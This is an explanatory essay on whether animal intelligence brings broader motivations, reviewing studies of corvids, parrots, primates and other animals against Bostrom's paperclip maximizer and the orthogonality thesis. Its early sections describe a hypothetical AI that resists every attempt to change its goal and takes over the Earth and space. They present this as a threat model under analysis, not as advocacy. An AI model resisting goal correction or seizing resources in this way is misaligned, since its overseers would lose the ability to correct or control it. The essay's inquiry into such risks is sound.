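# Do more intelligent animals have broader motivations, and what would that imply for AI?

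## The argument from animal intelligence, and what it opposes

Crows, parrots, apes and octopuses are among the animals that researchers most often describe as intelligent. They solve problems their ancestors never met, and many of them have large brains for their size. Many also do things with no evident benefit, such as handling unfamiliar objects, playing, and putting old behavior to new uses. The question is whether these behaviors are linked to general intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems of many different kinds. Skill at one kind of problem is not enough to show general intelligence. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clark's nutcracker, a member of the crow family, remembers around 10,000 places where it has stored food, but that alone would not show that the bird could solve a different kind of problem, such as opening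 a latch.

*Function and flexibility of object exploration in kea and New Caledonian crows* (Lambert, Schiestl and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with two of these groups. The researchers gave eight kea (a New Zealand parrot) and six crows sets of new objects to explore, without rewarding them with food. Some objects looked alike but differed in weight. Others were lengths of rope, half of them stiffened by a hidden wire. The researchers then taught the birds a task in which only a heavy object, or only a stiff one, would yield food, and let them explore another set of new objects with the baited apparatus in view. Several birds of both species later chose the working tool more often than chance, but only when they had handled the objects beforehand, so exploring was useful. Yet the birds explored no longer and no differently once they had learned that such objects could bring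 food, which would be surprising if they were exploring to get food. The result is suggestive at most, because there were only fourteen birds and possibly none of them connected the new objects with the task.

Chimpanzees will give up some food to watch other chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, Lewis, Ritov and colleagues (2025) offered sixteen chimpanzees a box that dispensed jackfruit seeds and another that held a tablet. In one-minute trials, the animals spent about 40 seconds away from the food when the tablet played a video of chimpanzees fighting, and about 35 when it was blank. Only the males spent more time at the tablet itself, and because the blank tablet was also silent, any noisy video might have had the same effect. In *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025)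 report that three of the nine octopuses in their laboratory learned to unscrew the cap of a test tube to get a shrimp. After eating the shrimp, all three let the cap float off on the current, caught it, and let it go again, more than five times in a row.

One explanation is that the evolution of general intelligence brings a wider set of wants. Another is that a third factor, such as a varied diet or a complicated social life, produces both. Which explanation is right now matters outside biology, because the first seems to count against a well-known account of how AI could be dangerous.

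### The paperclip maximizer and the orthogonality thesis

In that picture, a very capable machine pursues one goal without limit. The usual example comes from Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine resists every attempt to change its goal and converts first the Earth, then increasing portions of space, into paperclip factories. This could happen without malice, through a mistake the engineers made in the goal system.

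Such a machine is a single-goal maximizer, an agent that makes every choice to get as much as possible of one thing. Its behavior could still be varied. A paperclip maximizer would study metallurgy, prospect for ore and run experiments, perhaps more diligently than any human scientist. But its motivations to do these things would be instrumental, meaning that they serve another motivation. Its only terminal motivation, meaning a motivation to get or do something for its own sake, would be for paperclips. People seem to be different. Bostrom described the human mind as an evolved mixture of "state-dependent competing drives" and doubted that it always has a top goal. An agent with several terminal motivations has plural motivations.

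The paperclip story rests on a more general claim, which Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes", meaning that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Even a genius could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and his main reason for the thesis is that this skill can serve any goal. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

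The thesis is about which agents are possible, so the animals that happen to have evolved on Earth cannot settle whether it is true. Finding a thousand curious species would not prove that a highly intelligent agent without curiosity is impossible. Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that a critic would have to show that, for some goal, neither training nor evolutionary pressure could ever produce a highly efficient intelligence with that goal.

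They can bear on what is likely. Bostrom noted that his thesis does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. The website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point in *Orthogonality*: any given method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instill than others. But Bostrom also ventured a prediction of this kind. An intelligent alien, he thought, would probably have motives to do with food, injury, predators and offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need care about none of these, and one with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The argument from animals is aimed at that expectation, and it can leave the thesis standing. (Writers have since defended stronger and weaker readings of the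 thesis, and a 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible while denying that realistic training and competition would yield one.)

### The argument in five premises

The argument has several steps, and they can fail separately. After each premise stands the title of the section that tests it.

1. Natural selection favored general intelligence in some animal lineages. ("Brain size, general intelligence and behavioral innovation")
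2. Animals in those lineages innovate more, seek novelty more and play more than other animals do. (The same section for innovation; then "Attraction to novelty and fear of it" and "Play")
3. These behaviors reveal plural terminal motivations. ("What makes an animal's motivations broad or narrow")
4. Selection for intelligence caused those motivations. ("Whether selection for intelligence causes broader motivations" and "Why natural selection would build several drives")
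5. The same cause operates when developers train an AI for general capability. ("How training an AI differs from natural selection" and "Whether capable AI systems have broad or narrow motivations")

The conclusion is that an AI trained for general capability is unlikely to be a narrow maximizer. The section "What the animal evidence says about single-goal maximizers" covers whether this would follow even if the premises were true.

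At first sight, a good deal of evidence supports premises 1 and 2. Biologists define behavioral innovation as a new behavior, or a new use of an old one, not previously seen in a population. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, reviewed studies of birds and primates in which groups that innovate more, use more tools and learn more from each other also have larger brain regions that support flexible behavior. According to Miller and colleagues, crows and their relatives have brains about as large for their bodies as those of great apes, and innovate more often than any other group of birds, with parrots close behind.

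Premise 3 is harder to establish because the same behavior can have different motives. A single-goal maximizer would also explore whenever exploring helped it reach its goal. Psychologists therefore look for animals that seek information they cannot use. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which an animal picks one of two options, then waits a few seconds for food that may or may not come. One option immediately signals whether food will come, while the other gives no such information. The signal does not affect the food, yet both pigeons and starlings tend to pick the option that gives it, even if that option yields only a fifth as much food on average.

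That may be a terminal motivation to know, or the signal for "food is coming" could have become attractive by association because it precedes food. The second explanation fits the fact that pigeons show little interest in a signal that brings only bad news. Either explanation is a problem for the argument. If the birds have only learned to associate the signal with food, the experiment is not evidence of curiosity. But if they are curious, rats and mice are too by the same test, so curiosity is not special to the lineages best known for intelligence.

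The difficulty with premise 4 is that correlation does not establish causation. Suppose that ecological generalists, species that use many foods or habitats, benefit from both flexible learning and an interest in unfamiliar objects. Then intelligence and curiosity would occur together in nature even though neither caused the other. In that case, an AI developer who trained only for intelligence would have no reason to expect curiosity as well.

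The best-developed objection to premise 5 is *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website that also published *Orthogonality*. It accepts that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody could foresee, but denies that a machine would need the feeling. A planner can instead estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something before it acts, and investigate whenever the estimate is high enough. Similarly, good chess players protect their pawns without being fond of them. If that is right, training could produce a machine that investigates because of such a calculation, without the drive that evolution gave animals.

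The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though. According to the same page, language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences of real AI systems to be "wildly complex" rather than a craving for one substance. They disagree with the argument from animals about *which* preferences to expect. An AI that wanted two hundred things, none of them human welfare, would still fit the argument's conclusion. So a reader who accepts all five premises has reason to doubt that AI will be a paperclip maximizer, but not yet to think that it will be safe.

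### Fitness and what an animal wants

Natural selection occurs when organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others because of those differences. Over many generations, the traits that led to more offspring become common. Elliott Sober's *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* (2024) defines fitness as an organism's ability to survive and reproduce. Selection affects a trait such as height when individuals of different heights differ in fitness.

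Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, called the inference that animals want fitness a confusion of two levels. Selection is a process that runs over generations and has no goal, although its results can make it look as if it had one. Some animals do have goals, in the sense that mechanisms in their brains represent a state of affairs and steer toward it. Selection kept those mechanisms because they led to reproduction in past environments, but the animal need not represent reproduction or desire it. The LessWrong wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the point with taste. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They do not, because human taste evolved in environments where calories were worth pursuing.

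An Australian beetle shows that an animal can keep pursuing a cue when it doesn't lead to offspring. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) retells the observations of the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, who found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The beetles stayed until the researchers removed them, and one held on while ants bit its genitals. The bottles were long dry, so beer was not the attraction. Scientific American's *Ignobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* explains Gwynne and Rentz's proposal that the glass resembled an exceptionally fine female, browner and shinier than any real one. Pursuing such cues leads a male to father offspring as long as females are the only large, brown, shiny things around, but the male on the bottle follows the same cues without being able to reproduce.

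The argument is intuitively appealing largely because selection on a single measure, fitness, produced animals that want food, warmth, mates, safety and, perhaps, something new to look at. One selection criterion can therefore produce many wants, but the set need not be broad or sensible, since the same process produced both the kea and the beetle.

### Why twenty species may be only two cases

Most of the evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes from comparisons between species, which can mislead when the species share ancestors. Suppose a researcher finds twenty species that are both playful and large-brained, all of them in two families. If the ancestor of each family already had a large brain and already played, its descendants may have inherited both traits. The twenty species would then provide only two independent cases of the traits arising together.

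Twenty independent lineages provide much stronger evidence than two. If brain size had nothing to do with play, and each large-brained lineage had an even chance of being playful, the chance that two lineages would both be playful would be one in four. For twenty lineages, it would be one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Phylogenetic control is the statistical correction for the fact that related species resemble each other by descent. Biologists start from a family tree of the species, usually worked out from DNA, and test whether two traits, such as brain size and play, tended to change together along its branches. Species that inherited both traits unchanged add little evidence, but later changes do count. If a few species in one family evolved smaller brains and also stopped playing, that would be further evidence for the link.

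Researchers need a reliable evolutionary tree to correct for shared ancestry. *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens* points out that an earlier study of the New Caledonian crow's unusually large brain could not make this correction because nobody then knew how the crow species were related. Other corrections don't replace it. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* reports that large surveys have linked feeding innovations in birds to relative brain size (how much larger or smaller a brain is than body size predicts), even after adjusting for the number of species in each group. That adjustment stops big groups from dominating the count, but it doesn't account for the resemblance between relatives within and between groups.

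The same reasoning explains why biologists are so interested in animals that are only remotely related. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* puts the split between the kea's ancestors and ours at around 319 million years ago, long enough ago for curiosity to have evolved separately in each, and octopuses are even more distantly related to us. One parrot and one ape may therefore be better evidence than a dozen species of crow. But such cases are few, and even crows and parrots may not be two independent ones. Parrots are the closest living relatives of the perching birds, the order that includes crows, so whether they count separately depends on whether their common ancestor was already clever and playful.

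## What makes an animal's motivations broad or narrow

Biologists have to define "broad" before they can count the lineages that evolved broad motivations. An animal might be called broad because it wants many things for their own sake, behaves in many ways, uses many foods or habitats, pursues goals distant in space or time, or makes choices that no stable set of goals explains. Some animals are broad in one of these senses but narrow in another.

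### Five meanings of "broad"

A koala has many terminal motivations despite its very narrow diet. It eats almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, but it also seeks mates, cool places to rest and safety from predators, and it doesn't seek these as a way of getting leaves.

The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* has a wide diet and very simple behavior. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes that it eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs. It spares its own eggs only because a hormone it releases while laying them inhibits its mouth movements, not because it weighs a meal against its offspring.

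Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* specialize in hunting other spiders and have many ways of doing it, all of which serve a single motivation, to eat. A *Portia* plucks another spider's web in one rhythm after another until that spider comes closer. It will also take a long detour to attack from a better angle, even if it loses sight of the prey on the way.

Pacific salmon on their way to spawn may swim more than a thousand kilometers upriver, and by then they have stopped feeding. Their destination is remote, yet they pursue little else. (A salmon may not represent the spawning ground at all. It may only follow the smell of its home stream from one bend to the next.)

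Coherence is the degree to which one stable set of goals explains an animal's behavior. Pigeons will often take a small amount of food now over a larger amount a few seconds later, but choose the larger amount when both are delayed. Their choices are not fully coherent, even though only food is at stake.

The argument from animals depends on how many terminal motivations an animal has. An inventive or adaptable animal might have only one and, like the paperclip maximizer, do everything to serve it. An incoherent animal might also have only one and pursue it badly.

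### Drives and preferences

An animal that wants several things has to choose which to pursue now. In his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny contrasted two mechanisms that could make this choice, drives and preferences. Drives, such as thirst, signal that the body has left the state it needs to be in, and they often work through feeling. Preferences represent states of the outside world that the animal wants to bring about, which lets it plan. An animal with only a thirst drive looks for water when it is thirsty, whereas one with a preference might set out for a distant river before it gets thirsty.

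Sterelny thought drives would serve most animals well enough. Other organisms often gain by deceiving an animal, as when predatory fireflies imitate the flashes of a potential mate, so an animal can benefit from combining many cues into something like a belief. Natural selection doesn't favor deceptive signals between the organs of one body, because they all depend on the same animal's reproduction. Sterelny therefore expected signals of hunger and thirst to be reliable, and proposed that a built-in hierarchy could determine which takes priority when they conflict. He thought hominids, and perhaps a few other species, have preferences, but doubted that even humans are motivated entirely by them.

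Sterelny's account doesn't predict that more intelligent animals will simply want more things. An animal can learn new preferences and direct them at needs its ancestors never had, which might suggest that intelligence broadens motivation. But Sterelny also thought that preferences let an animal manage with fewer motivational states than it would need if it relied on drives.

Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, objects that signals inside the body are less reliable than Sterelny supposed. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors that evolved to detect digestible sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium the body already holds. Even perfect signals would not determine what an animal should do. A dehydrated animal can drink, but it can also eat, because almost all food contains some water. The nearest waterhole may also have a predator beside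 it, and frequent slight hunger does an animal far less harm than being eaten.

A fixed hierarchy handles competing needs badly. If thirst always overrides hunger, an animal will pass up a large meal for a sip of water even when it barely needs the water. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that selection can favor a more flexible system where the gains exceed the burden of the extra brain machinery. He uses "preference" for an internal state that ranks the actions open to an animal by their expected value, given its condition and surroundings. When the animal is dehydrated, actions that lead to water move up the ranking, without the animal having to plan or represent water as a goal.

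Part of the dispute is about words, since Spurrett grants that a drive works much like one of his preferences if it represents how strong a need is. The remaining question is whether animals compare their needs or let one simply switch off another, and the answer can differ within one animal. Spurrett imagines an omnivore that ranks its foods finely but switches from feeding to fleeing by a crude rule. Very hungry animals tolerate more danger while feeding than well-fed ones, so even the switch to flight often involves some weighing of hunger against danger.

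Preferences in Spurrett's sense do not require much intelligence. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, he points to a family of computer programs that learn to rank the actions available in each situation by how much reward they bring. These programs have no model of how the world works and nothing like beliefs about what will follow. Animals that learn from reward must also compare what they expected with what they got, and researchers have found such learning in bees, cockroaches, crabs and lobsters. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reports that evidence of animals weighing a reward against a risk of injury has shifted opinion about whether crabs and insects feel pain. So animals less intelligent than crows and apes can also compare one need with another.

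Whether an animal acts from drives or preferences does not determine how many terminal motivations it has. A thirsty animal wants water for its own sake in either case.

### A common currency for food and water

An animal cannot drink at the river and feed on the hill at the same time. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that, since different needs compete for the same muscles, the animal must compare them on a single scale, or common currency. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row is a day's supply that a small bird could choose.

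| Option | Seed (grams) | Water (milliliters) | 2 × seed + water | Seed × water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Suppose the bird will always trade 1 gram of seed for 2 milliliters of water, and the reverse. Its choices then follow the formula 2 × seed + water. It prefers B to both A and C, and doesn't care whether it gets A or C. Economists call such a formula a utility function. It assigns each option one number, and the animal picks the option with the highest number.

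A constant exchange rate is unrealistic, because a bird that followed the formula would choose the water in option D and starve. The forum post *Viewing animals as economic agents* makes the general point that no amount of water compensates an animal for having no food. Multiplying the two amounts avoids this problem and makes the exchange rate depend on what the bird already has. With supply A, the bird would give up only a third of a milliliter of water for another gram of seed, since 6 × 1⅔ is again 10. With supply C, where seed is scarce, it would give up 5 milliliters, since 2 × 5 is also 10.

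Either formula lets an observer describe the bird as maximizing one quantity, but the bird still has two terminal motivations. It seeks food and water each for its own sake, and the formula describes how it trades one against the other. The bird would still be maximizing if we added terms for safety, mates or the sight of something new, so an animal can have many motivations and still be a maximizer. The paperclip maximizer differs from the bird in that its formula contains only paperclips.

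The bird can compare its wants in a common currency and still want many things, because the currency could be the scale of comparison without being something the bird wants. Cabanac (1992) proposed in *Pleasure the common currency* that this currency is pleasure. If animals wanted food and water *only* for the pleasure they bring, each animal would indeed be a single-goal maximizer, but Cabanac's proposal does not require this. It is also doubtful that pleasure is the currency. Spurrett cites mountaineers, who keep climbing through considerable pain, and reports that most researchers on reward now think that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain processes. On their view, only wanting could explain the consistency of an animal's choices.

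Spurrett also distinguishes two claims that "common currency" can refer to. One is that an animal's choices fit a single ranking, and the other is that its brain computes such a ranking before it chooses. In a 1996 experiment relevant to both claims, Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover had rats choose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats find rewarding. The rats valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover inferred that the rat's brain must represent both rewards on one scale.

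Recordings from the brains of monkeys give mixed evidence on whether different rewards are valued on a single scale. Neurons that help control eye movements respond to the value of both drinks and social rewards, as a single scale would predict. But in a task where each option had several attributes, *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) found neurons that tracked the value of whichever attribute the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other attributes. An animal could perhaps compare options one attribute at a time and still choose as consistently as the bird in the example, so its consistency would not show that its brain contains anything like a utility function.

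### What consistent choice requires, and how animals fall short

A utility function can fit an animal's choices among a limited number of options only if the animal can rank any two of them (ties are allowed) and its rankings don't run in a circle. Suppose a bird prefers seed to berries, berries to worms, and worms to seed. If it has worms, it will give up a drop of water to exchange them for berries, another to exchange the berries for seed, and a third to get the worms back. It then has what it started with, minus three drops of water. Economists call such an agent a money pump.

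When amounts vary continuously, an animal's choices must meet another condition before a formula that gives each option a single number can reproduce them. An animal that prefers any sip of water, however small, to any amount of food fails this condition, even though its choices never form a circle. A fixed hierarchy of drives can therefore be orderly without an exchange rate between them. Choices between gambles must meet one more requirement: if an animal prefers seed to berries, it should also prefer a half chance of seed to a half chance of berries when the other half of the gamble is the same.

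An animal can change its mind and still be consistent. A bird that wants water at noon and seed at dusk is consistent if it drank in between, because the formula can include thirst as a variable. But if an observer could assume a new internal state after every surprising choice, any behavior would count as maximizing something. The description is informative only if the same formula predicts choices the observer has not yet seen.

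The pigeons' impatience does break the rules. Psychologists find that many animals value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Suppose a reward's value is its amount ÷ (1 + delay in seconds), and a pigeon can have 2 pellets after 1 second or 5 pellets after 6 seconds. The small reward is worth 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and the large one 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71, so the pigeon takes the small one. If both delays were 10 seconds longer, the small reward would be worth 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17, and the large one 5 ÷ 17, or about 0.29, so the pigeon would prefer the large one. But if it could choose again ten seconds later, it would switch to the small one, even though it had learned nothing new.

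An option the animal would never take can also affect its choice between two others. Spurrett attributes both failures to the way nervous systems limit how much signaling they do. Neurons have a limited range of activity, so they represent quantities relative to a shifting baseline, much as the eye adjusts to the average brightness of a room. If the brain represents values in this way too, a poor third option widens the range it has to cover and makes the two good options look more alike. On this account, animals approximate a consistent ranking only as closely as the benefit justifies the extra signaling. These failures make an animal's choices less consistent without adding to the number of things it wants.

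### How experiments test for exploration as an end in itself

Exploration may not be a terminal motivation, because an animal might explore only to find food. One test is to make exploring useless and see whether the animal stops. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* describes a task in which monkeys could sometimes improve their later choices by trying an option that looked worse. In some conditions, the researchers showed the monkeys what reward the option they had not chosen would have given. The monkeys then stopped exploring strategically, as we would expect if they had been exploring for information that could help them get more reward.

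If an animal keeps exploring when exploring cannot bring a reward, exploration may be a terminal motivation. But the animal may not have noticed that exploring is useless, or may have kept a habit from a time when exploring did bring food. The case for a terminal motivation is stronger if the behavior persists over many unrewarded trials, since habits learned for food usually fade once the food stops. It is stronger still if the animal gives something up to explore. A motivation can be terminal whatever the reason selection favored it, including that exploring helped the animal's ancestors find food.

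In 1950, the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of motivation still had great influence. The online textbook page *competence motivation* explains that Hull thought all motivation aims to reduce an uncomfortable state such as hunger. In a classic experiment that year, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer put a mechanical puzzle, held shut by devices such as a pin, a hook and a hasp, in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for twelve days, and never rewarded them for opening it. Four other monkeys received the same puzzle already taken apart. In later tests, the monkeys that had lived with the closed puzzle were far better at opening it. When the researchers then hid food in the puzzle, it disrupted these monkeys' performance.

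The monkeys evidently learned to solve the puzzle without getting food from it. But captive monkeys get food by handling things all their lives, so they may have come to like handling things because they associate it with food, and twelve days may be too short for that attraction to wear off. Food disrupted their work on the puzzle, which is some evidence against this explanation. If the monkeys had been working in the faint hope of food, one might expect real food to have helped.

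Three years later Robert Butler put rhesus monkeys in a closed box with two small doors, each marked with a card of a different color. One color marked the unlocked door, and a monkey that pushed it open could look out at the laboratory for thirty seconds. The monkeys learned which color to push with the view as their only reward. They may have been hoping to see someone bring food, or they may have wanted relief from the monotony of the box. A follow-up by Butler and Harlow makes the food explanation less likely. According to a textbook caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a toy train was a strong incentive to look out, and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. Monotony is harder to rule out, but an animal that wants something to look at because it is bored may still want it for its own sake, even if a richer environment would have made the want weaker.

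### Paying for useless information

Monkeys will even give up water for information they cannot use. In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin had thirsty monkeys choose between gambles for water. After one kind of gamble, a cue immediately showed whether the monkey had won. After the other, a cue appeared just as quickly but gave no information about the result. Either way, the result came after the same short wait, and the monkey could not change it. The monkeys regularly chose the informative gamble even when it offered less water.

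This is better evidence than unrewarded exploration in a bare cage, because the monkeys gave up something they needed. The objection to the similar experiments with pigeons and starlings also applies here, since a cue that regularly comes before water may become attractive in itself. Advance notice might also help a monkey prepare to drink, which would make the information slightly useful.

Monkeys look at cues that predict a reward partly out of curiosity and partly because the cues are attractive. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, monkeys could choose whether to look at such cues, but were not rewarded for looking. The researchers varied what the monkeys already knew about the odds of a reward. A monkey that looked only to reduce its uncertainty should look most when a reward is as likely as not, while one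 drawn only by the cues' attractiveness should look more as the reward becomes more likely. Both factors mattered, and some monkeys looked much more readily than others. In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, two monkeys could uncover a hidden cue by holding their gaze on it. The odds of a reward and the uncertainty about it again both affected how often they did so.

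Experiments can also avoid this problem by leaving food out. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques an unrewarded touchscreen game resembling hide-and-seek. The monkeys chose between two buttons. Both made a puppet appear, but its position was less predictable with one than with the other. When the difference was large enough to notice, the monkeys' choices shifted toward the moderately unpredictable button, whether the other was more predictable or less. Association with food is unlikely to explain this preference, because neither button produced any.

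However, looking is not always a sign of curiosity. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, monkeys could look into tubes before choosing one. When it was obvious which tube held the food, they still looked in 44% of trials, and their first look was almost always into the baited tube. They may have been checking on the food, or they may just have liked looking at it.

### Working for food when free food is available

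Rats will press a bar for food even when a dish of the same food is open beside them. The psychologist Glen Jensen reported this behavior, now called contrafreeloading, in 1963. He had first trained the rats to press the bar, and the more often pressing had produced food in training, the more they kept pressing after the dish was added. This favors the explanation that the pressing was a habit left over from training.

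Habit does not explain every case. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes an experiment in which gerbils preferred hard-to-reach food when it was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both. This fits the idea that animals work partly to learn where food is, in case the easy supply runs out. *Food Grinding Behavior* notes that hunger weakens the behavior, which would make sense if animals gather information when they don't urgently need to eat. Gathering information may be instrumental, if a gerbil expects to need the knowledge later, or terminal, if it just likes to investigate hidden things.

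*Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* adds another possibility. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White proposed that animals need to control and change their surroundings, so success at a task is its own reward. That need would be a terminal motivation to do things rather than to find things out. The goat study also notes that nobody has reported contrafreeloading in animals in the wild. The behavior may depend on the plentiful food and free time of captivity.

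Contrafreeloading doesn't seem to be limited to the lineages best known for intelligence. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists chimpanzees, crows and kea among the species that do it, but also chickens, cattle and Siamese fighting fish. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* found that pet dogs will work for food but don't prefer to, and *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021) found that cats would rather have it free. The tasks differed too much to rank these species by how willingly they work. But if contrafreeloading does reveal a terminal motivation, fish and chickens have it too, so an animal can want more than food without having a large brain.

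## Brain size, general intelligence and behavioral innovation

To test whether natural selection favored general intelligence in some lineages, and whether animals in those lineages innovate more than others, researchers need a measure of intelligence that works across species. It is hard to design a test that is fair to animals as different as lemurs and gorillas, so many researchers have looked for correlations between abilities. If species that are good at one kind of problem also tend to be good at unrelated kinds, a shared capacity could be the reason.

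### A general factor across species

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a general factor he called g. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, g accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. If there were a general factor across species, animals in the species that use the most tools would usually also invent the most and learn the most from each other.

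Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked for this pattern in primates. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others and the extraction of hidden food, and took reports of deception from an existing collection. Sixty-two species had at least one report. They adjusted the totals for how much biologists had studied each species, and removed most reports that would have counted twice, such as the invention of a tool, which is both innovation and tool use.

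All five measures tended to rise together. The correlations between pairs averaged about 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the measures that captured the most variation among species. It captured 65% of that variation.

That figure should be compared with 20%, which is what the best weighted sum of five measures would capture if they were completely uncorrelated. In general, if *k* measures all correlate with each other at strength *r*, the best weighted sum captures (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k* of the variation. Five measures correlated at 0.6 give 3.4 ÷ 5, or 68%, which is close to what the researchers found.

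The primate factor is well above that baseline. It still captured 53% when the researchers controlled for phylogeny, and it held up when they left out the great apes, whose behavior observers may be quicker to call clever. Species with high scores also tended to do well on an index of laboratory performance that Robert Deaner and colleagues had compiled from many tasks, so the field reports probably at least partly reflect real differences in ability. Reader and colleagues placed the scores on the primate family tree and inferred that high general intelligence evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

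A factor across species can arise without any general capacity, though. Nimble hands would help monkeys use tools, crack nuts and find new ways to feed, so those measures would correlate across species even if the nimbler species were no better at other problems. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, warns that correlations across primate species may be spurious in this way, and recommends studying differences between individuals of one species. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g is a feature of a population, and so does not tell us how many kinds of problem any one individual can solve.

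Studies within species have given mixed support for general intelligence. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, found evidence of a general factor in pigeons, as earlier studies had in mice and several other birds. In studies of this kind, a general factor typically explains between 30% and 60% of the variation. But Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of abilities and found an average of only 0.185, which they considered relatively weak support for general intelligence. Both results can be true, because by the formula above, five tests correlated at 0.185 yield a factor that captures about 35% of the variation, and 20% would be there even if the tests had nothing in common. However, a single test of one animal on one day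 is a noisy measure, and noise pulls correlations toward zero, so the abilities themselves may be more closely related than the scores.

### Can researchers separate thinking from seeing and handling?

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that there is a general cognitive capacity to measure. Many researchers control for differences in animals' senses and limbs so that they can compare thinking alone. Barton and Barrett argue that the brain has no line separating thinking from perception and movement. The first area of the cortex to process vision is about half as large in macaques as in humans, while later visual areas are only about a seventh as large. Those later areas also take part in attention, working memory and dealing with numbers, so it is unclear whether their growth in humans improved vision or thought.

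On this view, a crow and an ape have each evolved skills suited to their own bodies, and saying that both evolved general intelligence judges them by a human standard. Reader and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that general processes coexist with specialized ones, and accept that larger brains may help by improving vision and movement. This barely weakens the argument from animals, which needs only a general capacity to solve new problems, even if that capacity comes from better vision and movement.

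The psychologist Euan Macphail went further and claimed that no nonhuman vertebrate is more intelligent than any other. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews this claim and the importance of what Macphail called contextual variables. These are factors other than intelligence that can make an animal fail a test, such as not seeing the cue well, being unable to work the lever, or not much wanting the food. Few comparisons rule out all of them. Differences in motivation are especially awkward for the question in this report, because if one species tries harder than another, a test of intelligence may be measuring what the animals want.

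### Absolute size, relative size and neuron counts

Brain size is easier to measure than intelligence, but there are several ways to measure it. Absolute brain size is the brain's weight or volume. Relative brain size compares that with what the species' body size predicts. Suppose a typical 1-kilogram mammal has a 10-gram brain and a typical 8-kilogram mammal has a 40-gram brain. A 1-kilogram species with a 20-gram brain would have half the absolute brain size of the larger mammal but twice its relative brain size, because its brain is twice as heavy as its body size predicts.

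One reason to measure brain size relative to body size is that a bigger body may need more brain just to run it, leaving only the excess for anything else. However, what an animal can do may depend on its absolute brain size. Relative size can also mislead, because it rises when a species evolves a smaller body and keeps the same size brain.

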